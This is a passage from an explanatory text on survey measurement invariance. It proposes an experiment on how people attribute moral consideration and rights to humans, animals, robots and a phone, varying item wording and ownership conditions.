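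Statisticians call a scale invariant if people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers, apart from random error, whichever being they are judging. A simple model of an answer is

answer = *a* + *b* × attitude + random error,

where *a* is the item's starting level and *b* is how much the answer depends on the attitude. Suppose the attitude is concern for a being's own sake, and someone has a concern of 4 for both a dog and a robot. If *b* is 0.5 and *a* is 3 for the dog, her expected answer to "nobody should damage it" is 5. For the robot, *a* might be 4 because robots are expensive, so her expected answer is 6. The robot seems to matter more to her, but only its price has made the difference.

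Researchers can test whether *a* and *b* are the same for each being, but on the profile view the result can be ambiguous. Suppose people who care equally about a dog and a robot are much less willing to let the robot vote than the model predicts. They may understand "vote" differently for a robot, or they may understand it the same way and think that robots have a different profile. Because the model uses a single attitude to explain all the items, the test can't distinguish a real difference in one component from a difference in how people understand the item.

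An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the circumstances as well as the being. It might include 3,600 adults, 600 for each of six beings: an adult human, an infant, a dog, a robot that can suffer, a robot that feels nothing, and a phone. Each participant would judge only one being, on several components with three items each. For half the participants, the items would use the same words whichever being they judged, such as "nobody may leave it without food or power for a day". For the other half, the items would match the stakes across beings, such as "nobody may leave it without food or power until it suffers permanent damage". If the dog's advantage over the robot disappeared when the stakes matched, it would probably have come from the wording.

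The researchers would also tell half of each group that the being has no owner or family and that nobody else will ever find out what happens to it. This would show how much people protect the being for someone else's sake. If support for not damaging a robot fell sharply in this condition while support for not hurting a dog stayed the same, many people had probably been protecting the robot's owner. The phone would be a check, because support for protecting an ownerless phone should be close to zero.

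Researchers would avoid mixing up the four meanings of "level" by asking participants separately what each right covers, how sure they are that it exists and what would justify overriding it. For the last question, participants could choose from a list of reasons ranging from a moment's amusement to saving a human life. The researchers would then calculate the share of participants who affirm each right, without treating that share as a measure of the right's strength.

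Finally, participants would explain some of their answers in their own words. If someone said that a robot should not vote because its manufacturer could control its vote, they would have understood the question and given a reason for treating the robot differently. But if they said that robots have no hands to mark a ballot, the researchers would need to reword the item before comparing scores on it.
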